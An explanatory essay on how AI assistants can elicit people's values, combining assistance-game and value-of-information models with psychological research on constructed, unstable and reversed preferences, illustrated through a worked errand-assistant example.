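# How an AI should question people about their values: what elicitation research implies

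## Why an AI would ask, and how it learns from an answer

Elicitation means using a set procedure to get a person's judgement for use in a decision or a model. For example, a risk analyst might ask an engineer how likely a valve is to fail within ten years, or a health economist might ask a patient how much remaining life she would give up to be rid of an illness. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have studied such questions for decades, and much of what they have found is about how the form and wording of a question often change the answer.

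Some AI designs have the AI ask people what they want and revise its estimate of their values from the replies. Researchers pursue these designs because nobody knows how to write the values down as rules. In a 2018 talk, the philosopher Amanda Askell used the example of the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing a person over while shaking their hand breaks the rule, but pushing them out of the path of a car does not. People see the difference at once, but a programmer would have to spell out what counts as harm and what justifies it for every situation the AI might face.

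### The assistance game

Researchers usually model this kind of learning as an assistance game, in which an AI and a person share a goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard form. A human and a robot act in the same world over a series of turns, and after each turn both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human cares about. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a prior, a probability for each value θ might take, and must learn more about θ from what the human does.

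In earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watched a person and inferred the goal that would explain the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning might come to want coffee itself. Sharing the reward prevents this, because the robot's aim is then always the human's reward. Second, a robot that only watches misses most of what a willing teacher could convey. Someone making coffee efficiently for herself has no reason to point out where she keeps the spare supplies, and the robot cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

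An example from the same work shows how the shared reward changes behaviour. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total, and the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because the robot's output also counts towards her reward, she does better by choosing items that show the robot what she values, even though they aren't the ones she likes best.

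The robot and the human receive the same payoff, which gives the robot a reason to ask without being programmed to be curious. A wrong guess about θ lowers that payoff, so a question whose answer could change the robot's next action raises the payoff it can expect. The robot has no such reason if it is already certain of θ, or if every value of θ it finds plausible calls for the same action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. In this setting, an AI's picture of someone's values is therefore a set of possibilities with a probability attached to each.

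### From an answer to a belief

A query is a question the AI asks a person to learn about their values. To learn anything from the answer, the AI needs a response model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce their answers. If the AI assumed that people answered at random, a "yes" would give it no reason to change its beliefs about their values.

Economists ran into the same need when they stopped asking people for the most they would pay for something and began to ask whether they would pay some stated sum. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, spell out the consequence. The open question yields a dollar figure directly. The closed one yields a yes, which puts a lower bound on what the person would pay, or a no, which puts an upper bound on it. To get from such bounds to a number, the analyst has to add a statistical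 model. The usual one is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(v − p)))

Here v is what the thing is worth to the person, p is the price in the question, and b measures how consistently the person's answers follow their value. The chance of a yes is one half when v equals p, approaches 1 as v rises above p, and approaches 0 as v falls below p. The parameter b sets how steep this curve is.

The same curve has several names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it the multinomial logit model or, for choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses "Boltzmann-rational" for a person whose chance of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. The curve is also used outside assistance games, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers commonly use. In RLHF, people compare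 pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains against the reward model. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the reward model normally uses this formula with a single fixed b, which in effect treats every departure from a person's real preference as even, patternless noise.

The fields differ on where the noise comes from. In Hanemann and Kanninen's account, the person knows her preferences with certainty, and the random part represents what the investigator cannot see. If, from the investigator's point of view, her willingness to pay follows a logistic distribution around v, then the formula above gives exactly the chance that it exceeds p. In the machine-learning interpretation, the person herself is inconsistent. The algebra is the same for one answer but not for two,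 because if the hidden part is a fixed fact about the person, asking her the same question again yields nothing new.

Suppose an assistant runs errands for a woman named Ana and needs to know how many dollars she would pay to save an hour of her time. This is a trade-off rate, the amount of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. To keep the arithmetic short, the assistant considers only two hypotheses, $10 and $40, and treats them as equally likely. It assumes b is 0.1 per dollar and asks Ana whether she would pay $25 to save an hour.

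If the hour is worth $40 to Ana, the price is $15 below her value and the chance of a yes is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. If the hour is worth $10, the price is $15 above her value and the chance is about 18%. If she says yes, the AI revises its probabilities by Bayesian updating. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of a yes under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

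P($40 | yes) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.82

So a yes raises the probability of the $40 hypothesis from 50% to 82%, and a no would have lowered it to 18%. The assistant's average estimate of what Ana's hour is worth starts at $25 and rises to $34.53 after a yes or falls to $15.47 after a no.

Researchers often measure how much a question tells them in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and the assistant has that much uncertainty before it asks. After either answer from Ana, the odds are 82 to 18 and about 0.69 bits remain, so the question reduces the uncertainty by about 0.31 bits.

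Much depends on b. At 0.02 per dollar, the same yes would raise the probability of the $40 hypothesis only to 57%, and at 0.3 it would raise it to 99%. Assuming that Ana is perfectly consistent would throw information away. A perfectly consistent person says yes to $25 whether her hour is worth $30 or $300, so repeating the question would not help the assistant tell the two apart. Similarly, in a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot learning from demonstrations did best when it expected behaviour somewhere between random and flawless.

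### When a question is not worth asking

The 2016 game comes with no rule for weighing a question against the bother of answering it. Later researchers took one from decision theory, where the value of information is the amount by which an answer can be expected to improve the next decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for AI agents. Let V_now be the expected payoff of the best action on current beliefs. For a question q, the agent imagines each possible answer, updates on it, finds the best action it would then take, and averages the payoffs, weighting each answer by its probability. That average is V_after(q), and

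VoI(q) = V_after(q) − V_now

The agent picks the question for which VoI(q) minus the burden on the person is largest. If that difference is zero or less, it stops asking and acts.

Suppose a courier would save Ana an hour for $25. The assistant initially values her hour at $25 too, so it expects no net gain from hiring the courier, and V_now is zero. If Ana answers yes, the assistant values the hour at $34.53 and hires the courier, for an expected gain of $9.53. If she answers no, it doesn't hire the courier and gains nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so the question is worth about $4.76. Asking takes half a minute of Ana's time, which is worth between 8 and 33 cents under the two hypotheses, so the assistant should ask.

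If the courier charges $12 instead, the assistant hires the courier whatever the answer, because even after a no it values the hour at $15.47. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though it still yields 0.31 bits of information.

This gap between bits and payoff is the main argument against the common alternative of asking until uncertainty falls below some threshold. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that a measure of uncertainty alone can favour questions with no bearing on the task. Such a measure also doesn't account for stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on an animal guessing game, where a right answer earned 1 point, and on medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. Across these and two shopping-style tasks, with varying penalties per question, their rule matched or beat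 the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The burden a question places on a person is harder to quantify than its benefit. *Value of Information* subtracts a fixed penalty for each question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person whose attention is divided among several tasks, so an agent that finds a missing fact by itself leaves the person free to help with something else. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told an agent that its user was either a supervisor or a very busy executive. The agent asked the executive fewer questions and reached 56% of the checkpoints in its tasks, compared with 64.9% with the supervisor, but it gained nearly 50% more from each question.

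An AI can sometimes learn what a person wants by acting instead of asking. If Ana can cancel a courier with one tap, the assistant may learn as much by hiring one and seeing whether she objects as it would by asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their assistant this option, and when simulated users could correct it after the fact, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. This reasoning holds only if mistakes are easy to undo.

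### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For most of a decade, assistance games were limited to toy worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world, following a plan that only the person can see. A standard learning algorithm placed mostly wrong blocks early in training and ended up building almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Human players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

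This assistant never asked questions. It learned from what players did and from their corrections. For example, when a player broke a block off a wall that was too tall, it removed the rest of the row. Laidlaw and colleagues leave to future work a version for language models in which chat messages are the moves. They expect such training to encourage clarifying questions, which RLHF tends to discourage because it rewards single replies that people rate highly.

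They also compared several models of how a person plays, and the result matters for anyone who relies on a response model. Models that assumed people roughly maximise reward, including one that approximates the Boltzmann formula, predicted real players far worse than models trained on recordings of people. Placing hundreds of blocks is very different from answering one question about $25, so the result does not refute the formula for Ana, but it does show that a convenient assumption about people can fail badly when tested.

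Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have since applied the assistance game to language models. Their assistant, REVOIR, keeps several guesses about what the user wants, written in ordinary language, and has a language model score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the replies to a candidate question and asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Part of that lead came from examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it used one-eleventh of the questions. General-purpose reasoning models did not strike this balance on their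 own. On a separate question-answering test, they tended to ask for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

The users in these experiments were language models given scripted preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that some of the simulated behaviour agreed fairly well with human annotators, but a simulated user with a fixed script has a definite preference to report. They write that testing with real people is still to come.

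In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the players repeat many times. Lawrence Chan, who began working on assistance games as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, is more critical of this line of research. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, he writes that the formalism never gained much traction and was too hard to apply to large models, while the field adopted RLHF, a cruder method with no human acting alongside the AI and no explicit account of the human's uncertainty about their own preferences. REVOIR weakens the complaint about difficulty, though it uses the game as a rule for deciding when to ask and involves no training. REVOIR does not address Chan's other objection, that it is strange for the game to give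 the human full knowledge of θ when real people often have to find out what they want, and may even work out a preference while answering.

### Two branches of elicitation research

The formula for Ana's answer includes her value, the price and her consistency, but not how the assistant asks the question. The assistant might mention a $60 courier first, or describe the $25 as a fee, or as a saving she would be passing up. None of this changes the three terms or the update. If such details affect Ana's answer, the assistant will mistake an effect of its wording for a fact about her.

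Elicitation researchers have extensively studied when such details matter, in two largely separate branches. One branch, belief elicitation, asks experts to judge facts that nobody has yet been able to measure, such as the chance that a dam will fail or next year's inflation rate. Because the answers are about the world, researchers can often score them by waiting for the outcome or by mixing in questions whose answers they already know.

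Preference elicitation, the practice of finding out what people want, developed in decision analysis, economics and health research. In economics, Hanemann and Kanninen write about surveys that ask people whether they would pay a given sum, or vote for a given tax, to protect something with no market price, such as a wetland. In health, *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* sorts the methods into four families. People may choose between packages of attributes, rank them, rate them on a scale, or consider a trade (years of life for better health, say) that the researcher adjusts until both options seem equally good to them. Doctors already use some of these answers much as Ana's assistant plans to. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* describes tools in which a patient assigns personal weights to a list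 of concerns and receives a recommendation that reflects those weights.

Ana's trade-off rate is a preference, so no later event will show that the right figure was $40. A technique that works on factual questions may still help her assistant learn the rate, but the evidence for it does not automatically apply to preferences, because that evidence usually came from comparing answers with the truth.

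In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell made an early case for bringing this kind of knowledge into AI safety. Their basic scheme is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and optimise the AI to do well by that model. If people answered reliably and accurately, the only remaining problem would be the machine learning. But people have limited knowledge and various biases, so Irving and Askell expected some ways of asking to produce better answers than others. For instance, asking someone whether they prefer A or B might work less well than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. They proposed to find out which works better through experiments using only people, some of them playing the part of the AI, so that the research need not wait for the technology.

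They were mainly interested in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. But Askell also kept returning to the subject of questions in her talk the year before. Her example of a question simple enough to ask anyone was whether it is better to save a person 20 minutes or 10. She wanted social scientists to study, among other problems, whether some ways of phrasing a question help people judge it better.

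## Deciding what the question is meant to measure

An engineer who puts the chance of a valve failing within ten years at 5% is making a claim about the valve. When Ana says that an hour of her time is worth $40, it is less clear what her claim is about. The figure may be one she settled on years ago, a reflection of how busy she is this week, or something she worked out just now because the assistant asked. The assistant has to decide which of these to measure, because each calls for different questions.

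### What the elicitor loses when there is no true answer

On questions of fact, an elicitor can check the engineer's answers against outcomes, or ask seed questions, whose answers the elicitor already knows. The resulting scores show the engineer's calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The elicitor can then pay for accuracy, give more weight to experts with good records, or adjust downward for someone whose estimates are usually too high.

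None of these tools works on Ana's $40. Being unable to correct a bias may be the most serious loss, because an elicitor can know that something has distorted an answer without knowing in which direction. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference is hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

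Some preferences do rest on a fact. Infante and colleagues mention households buying energy from suppliers that offer the same product under different tariffs. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same energy, so someone who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake that an outsider can identify. Many questions of value also have factual parts. Whether Ana would pay $25 to avoid a queue depends on how long she expects the queue to be, and the assistant can ask for her estimate separately and check it.

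For the rest, the elicitor has to rely mostly on consistency. One test is response stability, or how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Another is procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of preference. The elicitor can also show Ana what her answer implies and see whether she stands by it. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because Ana's answers would also be consistent if the same advertisement pulled them towards $40 every week.

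### Settled, constructed or derived

Psychologists disagree about what is in a person's head before they are asked a question. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare the possibilities to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

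The first two umpires agree that there is a correct call. The corresponding view of values is that people have settled preferences, which they either know outright, like the multiplication table, or measure with some error, like body temperature. The formula for Ana's answer assumes the second version. Her value v exists before the assistant asks, and b describes how noisy the measurement is. If this is right, the assistant can deal with an unreliable answer by collecting more answers so that the errors cancel out.

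Slovic reviews evidence that fits the third umpire better. If preferences existed before the question, equivalent ways of asking should rank the options alike, yet people who choose one gamble over another often put a higher price on the one they rejected. Random error would not push most people in the same direction, and repeating either question would not remove the discrepancy. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, with no stored one to look up.

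Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, describe the change in outlook as a move from archaeology, which uncovers existing values, to architecture, which builds them. They propose a "building code" of guidelines to help elicitors avoid faults in the construction, and argue that it should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. For Ana's assistant, the two purposes could call for opposite conditions. To predict what she will pay at a shop counter, it should ask her under similar conditions, including the hurry. If it is deciding how to run her errands for the next year, it has reason to give her time and relevant facts.

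The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991), thinks values can be both stored and constructed. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), he and his colleagues point out that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. People have basic values and must infer specific preferences from them, using whatever cues their surroundings offer, and those surroundings are sometimes manipulative. Ana may be sure that evenings with her daughter matter more to her than a little extra money, yet never have worked out how many dollars an hour of that time is worth to her. The form of the question can affect the figure she gives even if it doesn't change her conviction.

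In a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Fischhoff asked members of the public about a proposed energy tax and a river clean-up, and found some evidence of this pattern. *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) reports that people seemed to understand in general how a limited budget constrains what they can give to environmental causes, but had trouble applying the idea to particular cases.

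Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides a valuation into four steps: someone specifies the question, and the respondent understands its terms, derives a value for that question, and expresses it. An odd answer can therefore come from a misunderstanding at the second step as well as from the inference. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, describe people adding details to a bare survey question to make it real enough to answer, and ignoring details of a complicated real choice to make it manageable. If Ana assumes that she must wait at home for the courier, a low figure is weak evidence of what an hour is worth to her, so the assistant should ask what she pictured before it updates anything.

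How an AI should question people therefore depends on which of the three views it accepts. If it thinks people's values are already settled, it should repeat its questions. If it thinks people construct their values when asked, it should be careful how it asks, because it is partly responsible for the answer. If it accepts Fischhoff's view, it should find out which basic values are at stake, then work out with the person what those values imply for the question. It should rely more on direct answers where the person has made similar choices before.

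### Is there a rational self beneath the biases?

If Ana's answers conflict, one option is to assume she made a mistake and try to work out what she would prefer if she hadn't made it. Economists and philosophers call this preference purification. The purified preferences are those a person would reveal with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. A response model that treats every departure from a "true" value as noise relies on a similar idea.

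Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They doubt that removing the shell's distortions would leave a consistent set of preferences. In their example, a cafeteria customer called Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his purified preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still needs some way to weigh one against the other. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reason alone must supply it. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is in front without making any error.

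The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose earlier work they had criticized, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) recounts his example of someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge soon afterwards. Ordinary facts about her seem enough to show that she would choose the fruit if she were fully rational.

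*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a rejoinder, describes Joe in more detail. He cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too strict with himself. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted leaving himself with only enough money for fruit. Someone had suggested asking Joe which situation best represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when he is asked.

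Beck defends purified preferences differently. On his account, they are the preferences a person would have if she met the requirements of structural rationality, meaning that her attitudes fitted together without contradiction. They don't have to come from any mental process she goes through, so the psychological objection doesn't apply. Beck also assumes that people themselves endorse these requirements, so nobody is imposing a planner's standards on them.

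This is a good answer to the charge that purification relies on imaginary psychology, but it is less useful to an AI that needs a number. A student could coherently value a mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, as long as they did so consistently, so coherence can require the student to settle on a figure but doesn't determine which. When a person's firm commitments favour one answer, as in Hausman's example, an AI can reasonably treat the other as a mistake. In a case like Joe's, it should be prepared to find no hidden ranking.

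### How often the same person changes an answer

Much of this argument concerns people who give different answers in different conditions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler test, asking people the same question repeatedly.

Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The first study recruited 30 people online, and its patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their criminal records. The second study recruited 82 people and used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in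 the second. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped which patient was on the left. They analysed only the participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Stability was the share of times a person picked the patient they picked more often. Someone who chose the same patient in eight out of ten showings would score 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Average stability was 99% or higher on the pairs nearly everyone judged the same way, and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs in the second study. Only one pair in the first study truly divided people, and its stability was about 90%. The abstract reports that around 10 to 18% of answers to controversial cases changed, but the results for individual pairs range from about 10 to 14%.

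Individuals varied widely around these averages. On controversial pairs, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs. A person who tossed a coin at each of twenty showings would score about 59% on average. Most people's answers were therefore far from random, but an AI would learn very little from a single answer from some of them.

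Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. The number of differences between the patients does not seem to be the reason either, though the evidence is limited. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial ones did, and people's answers to it were still 99% stable.

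Difficulty was a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so someone who kept switching on a pair would tend to receive closer scores for it. Still, the pattern matches the formula for Ana, which makes answers least predictable on close calls.

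The experiment also bears on whether the randomness in that formula comes from the person or only from what the investigator cannot see. When a person answers the same question differently from day to day, at least some of the randomness must come from her or her circumstances. An AI can then learn something from a second answer that it could not learn from the first.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate predictive model on each session and compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 74% for models of different people. This small gap is a poor measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people were trained on all of their sessions, while the models of the same person were trained on only one session each. Even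 for an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules, models from different sessions agreed only 88 to 89% of the time. The difference between 88% and 80% is a better guide to how much people really changed.

These findings come from small samples of mostly American volunteers with nothing at stake, answering one kind of moral question. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or be inconsistent about different things. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking once may be enough where preferences are clear, but that policies on matters this serious should not rest on studies that never check whether preferences change over time. An AI faces a trade-off in choosing questions, because the close calls that people answer least reliably also reveal most about where they draw the line.

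### What experience settles and what fades

If people construct their preferences, we might expect practice to make those preferences more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with unpleasant noises, which nobody has much experience of choosing. The 84 students in their first study earned points for listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. One group began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and a second by listening to the sounds themselves. A third made easy choices, in which one sound was plainly the worse deal, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone next chose one sound from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new sounds, and then divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each.

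Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often students chose a sound but later rated it below the alternative. These contradictions became less frequent during the task in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, which showed no significant trend. The researchers infer that hard choices had already stabilised those students' preferences. The evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect on confidence was much clearer, as students who had started with easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones, although they were no more consistent. An assistant that starts with easy questions might therefore make Ana sound more certain without making her answers more dependable.

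In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices among microwave ovens. They became faster, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Some of that drop may be due to the shorter time between the later choices and the ratings. None of the three studies tested people again on another day, so they show preferences settling during a session but not whether they stay settled.

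In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs and then choose between two offers, one with better pay and holidays and the other with a shorter commute and an office instead of a cubicle. By the time the students decided, their ratings had moved to favour the job they picked. A week later, their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about where they started. The students had also come to give less importance to their chosen job's drawbacks, and this showed no significant recovery after the week.

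A second experiment, with 82 students and an additional pair of jobs, found that the shift in desirability disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of four groups. In the fourth group, which chose the better-paid job of the original pair, ratings were still inflated. In both experiments, choosing strengthened people's existing preferences but didn't reverse them.

These findings can be reconciled with Hoeffler and Ariely's. Simon and colleagues suggest that lasting change is more likely when people compare unfamiliar features, as a first-time parent does when choosing a pushchair. The students in their study already had views about commutes and salaries. The job offers were also imaginary, and Simon and colleagues expect that people may keep reworking a decision they live with every day. Just after Ana has chosen a courier, she is likely to overstate how much she cares about whatever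 that courier does well. An assistant should therefore wait, ideally until another day, to ask about her lasting priorities.

### What a range about one's own values can mean

An assistant might sensibly let Ana answer with a range, such as "somewhere between $20 and $40" for the value of an hour. If an engineer is 90% sure of each of his ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true figure. Ana's range can't be interpreted this way until somebody specifies what the true figure would be in her case.

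The same ambiguity affects some existing evidence. In their later studies, Hoeffler and Ariely asked students how important a product's features were, and then for a range of acceptable values around each answer. The ranges narrowed as students made more choices, but this doesn't show whether the students were discovering a weight they already held, becoming steadier in applying one, or settling on one where they had none before.

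If Ana means that she hasn't thought it through, her range is a forecast of the conclusion she would reach on reflection. The assistant should ask what she would need to know to decide, help her find it, and then ask what figure she has reached. It could also ask beforehand, "If you thought about this for an evening, what figure would you expect to reach?" The assistant can check her answer the next morning, which restores a little of the ability to check answers that elicitors lose when they ask about values instead of facts.

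Reflection doesn't always lead to a single answer, though. Infante and colleagues discuss Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who noticed that his own choices between some large gambles broke the rules of his theory. He redescribed the gambles as tickets in a lottery, reconsidered his preferences and reversed one of his choices. The researchers see nothing wrong with that, but no reason to think his way of reflecting led to the uniquely correct answer. If Ana reaches $22 by thinking about her wages and $38 by thinking about her evenings, she may not settle on one figure by reflecting more.

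Ana may instead mean that the figure varies, perhaps from $20 on a quiet Sunday to $40 in a week with a deadline. The assistant should then ask what is different about the days when it is higher. If the difference is the deadline, her value is stable but depends on her circumstances, and the assistant should include them in its picture of her. Other influences are harder to justify. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most would have been hungrier. When something like hunger changes the answer, the assistant can ask Ana which occasions should count, and it should ask her on more than one of those occasions, for the reason Joe's case illustrates.

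If the variation has no pattern, repeating the question helps, but more for some people than others. Suppose a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time, about the average for the controversial kidney cases, and her lapses are independent of one another. The majority of three answers will match her usual one about 95% of the time. For someone who gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, asking three times raises the figure to only about 65%.

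The remaining possibility is that Ana has no precise value. She would refuse to pay more than $40 and gladly pay less than $20, but no figure in between is the right one. Improving the offer slightly can help test for this. If hiring a courier for $30 were exactly as good to her as doing the errand herself, taking a dollar off should make her prefer the courier. If she is still torn at $29, and again at $27, she may have no exact break-even point. The test isn't conclusive, because a dollar may barely change the answers of someone who chooses inconsistently. With b at 0.1, a dollar off raises the chance of a yes only from 50% to about 52%.

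How much the assistant should ask depends on what Ana's range represents. Suppose a courier would save her an hour for $28, and the hour is equally likely to be worth $20 or $40 to her. Using the average of $30, the assistant hires the courier, for an expected gain of $2. If it could learn the right figure first, it would hire only at $40, for an expected gain of $6, so the answer is worth $4. If the uncertainty is about what she would conclude on reflection, she has to think it through only once, and the assistant can use her conclusion for every later errand. If the figure varies from day to day, the assistant can gain her the $4 each time, but only by asking again or learning to recognise the days when her time is worth more. If there is no precise value, further questions about the figure gain her nothing.

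In that last case the assistant should stop trying to narrow the range and ask Ana how to handle offers within it. She might choose a simple rule, such as never spending more than $25 without checking, or prefer to decide each time as she feels. Either is harmless when only her own errand is at stake. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that a choice between two kidney patients matters to the patients even if the person choosing is indifferent.

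## Choosing the form of the question

To learn Ana's lasting trade-off rate between money and time, the assistant could use any of five common forms of question.

| Form | What the assistant might ask | What the answer gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "Would you rather pay $25 for a courier or spend an hour on the errand?" | An order between two options |
| Rating | "From 1 to 7, how appealing is paying $25 to save an hour?" | A strength of liking, on Ana's own scale |
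| Price or matching | "What price would make the courier exactly as good as doing the errand yourself?" | A trade-off rate |
| Importance weight | "How important is saving time, compared with saving money?" | A relative weight, if the amounts are clear |
| Open question | "What matters to you when I arrange your errands?" | Considerations the assistant may not have thought of |

A choice is quick to make, but it yields at most one bit of information. A matching question yields a figure in one step, but Ana has to find the exact point at which she would be torn. An open question leaves her to work out what is relevant and put it into words. Experiments since the early 1970s show that the order of preference often changes with the form of the question, which violates procedure invariance, the requirement that every form lead to the same order. The assistant therefore can't choose a form only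 by how much it learns for the effort.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone who would rather play one bet than another should also want more money to give it up. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 per play for the safer bet and $3.94 for the riskier one.

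In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. 127 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

This pattern reflects a bias rather than carelessness, so averaging answers to repeated questions would not remove it. Reversals of this kind made up 42.5% of all the pairs of answers, while the opposite kind, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, made up 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random mistakes would have made the two kinds equally common in these data.

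The researchers' explanation is that people use the same information differently when they price a bet and when they choose between bets. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a large prize. A choice offers no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes was related only to the prices students named, and the relative size of the possible losses only to their choices. This experiment asked students what they would pay to play a bet, and reversals were less common than with selling prices but still occurred.

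In a third experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and played for real money. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer of two bets all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the bet he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550.

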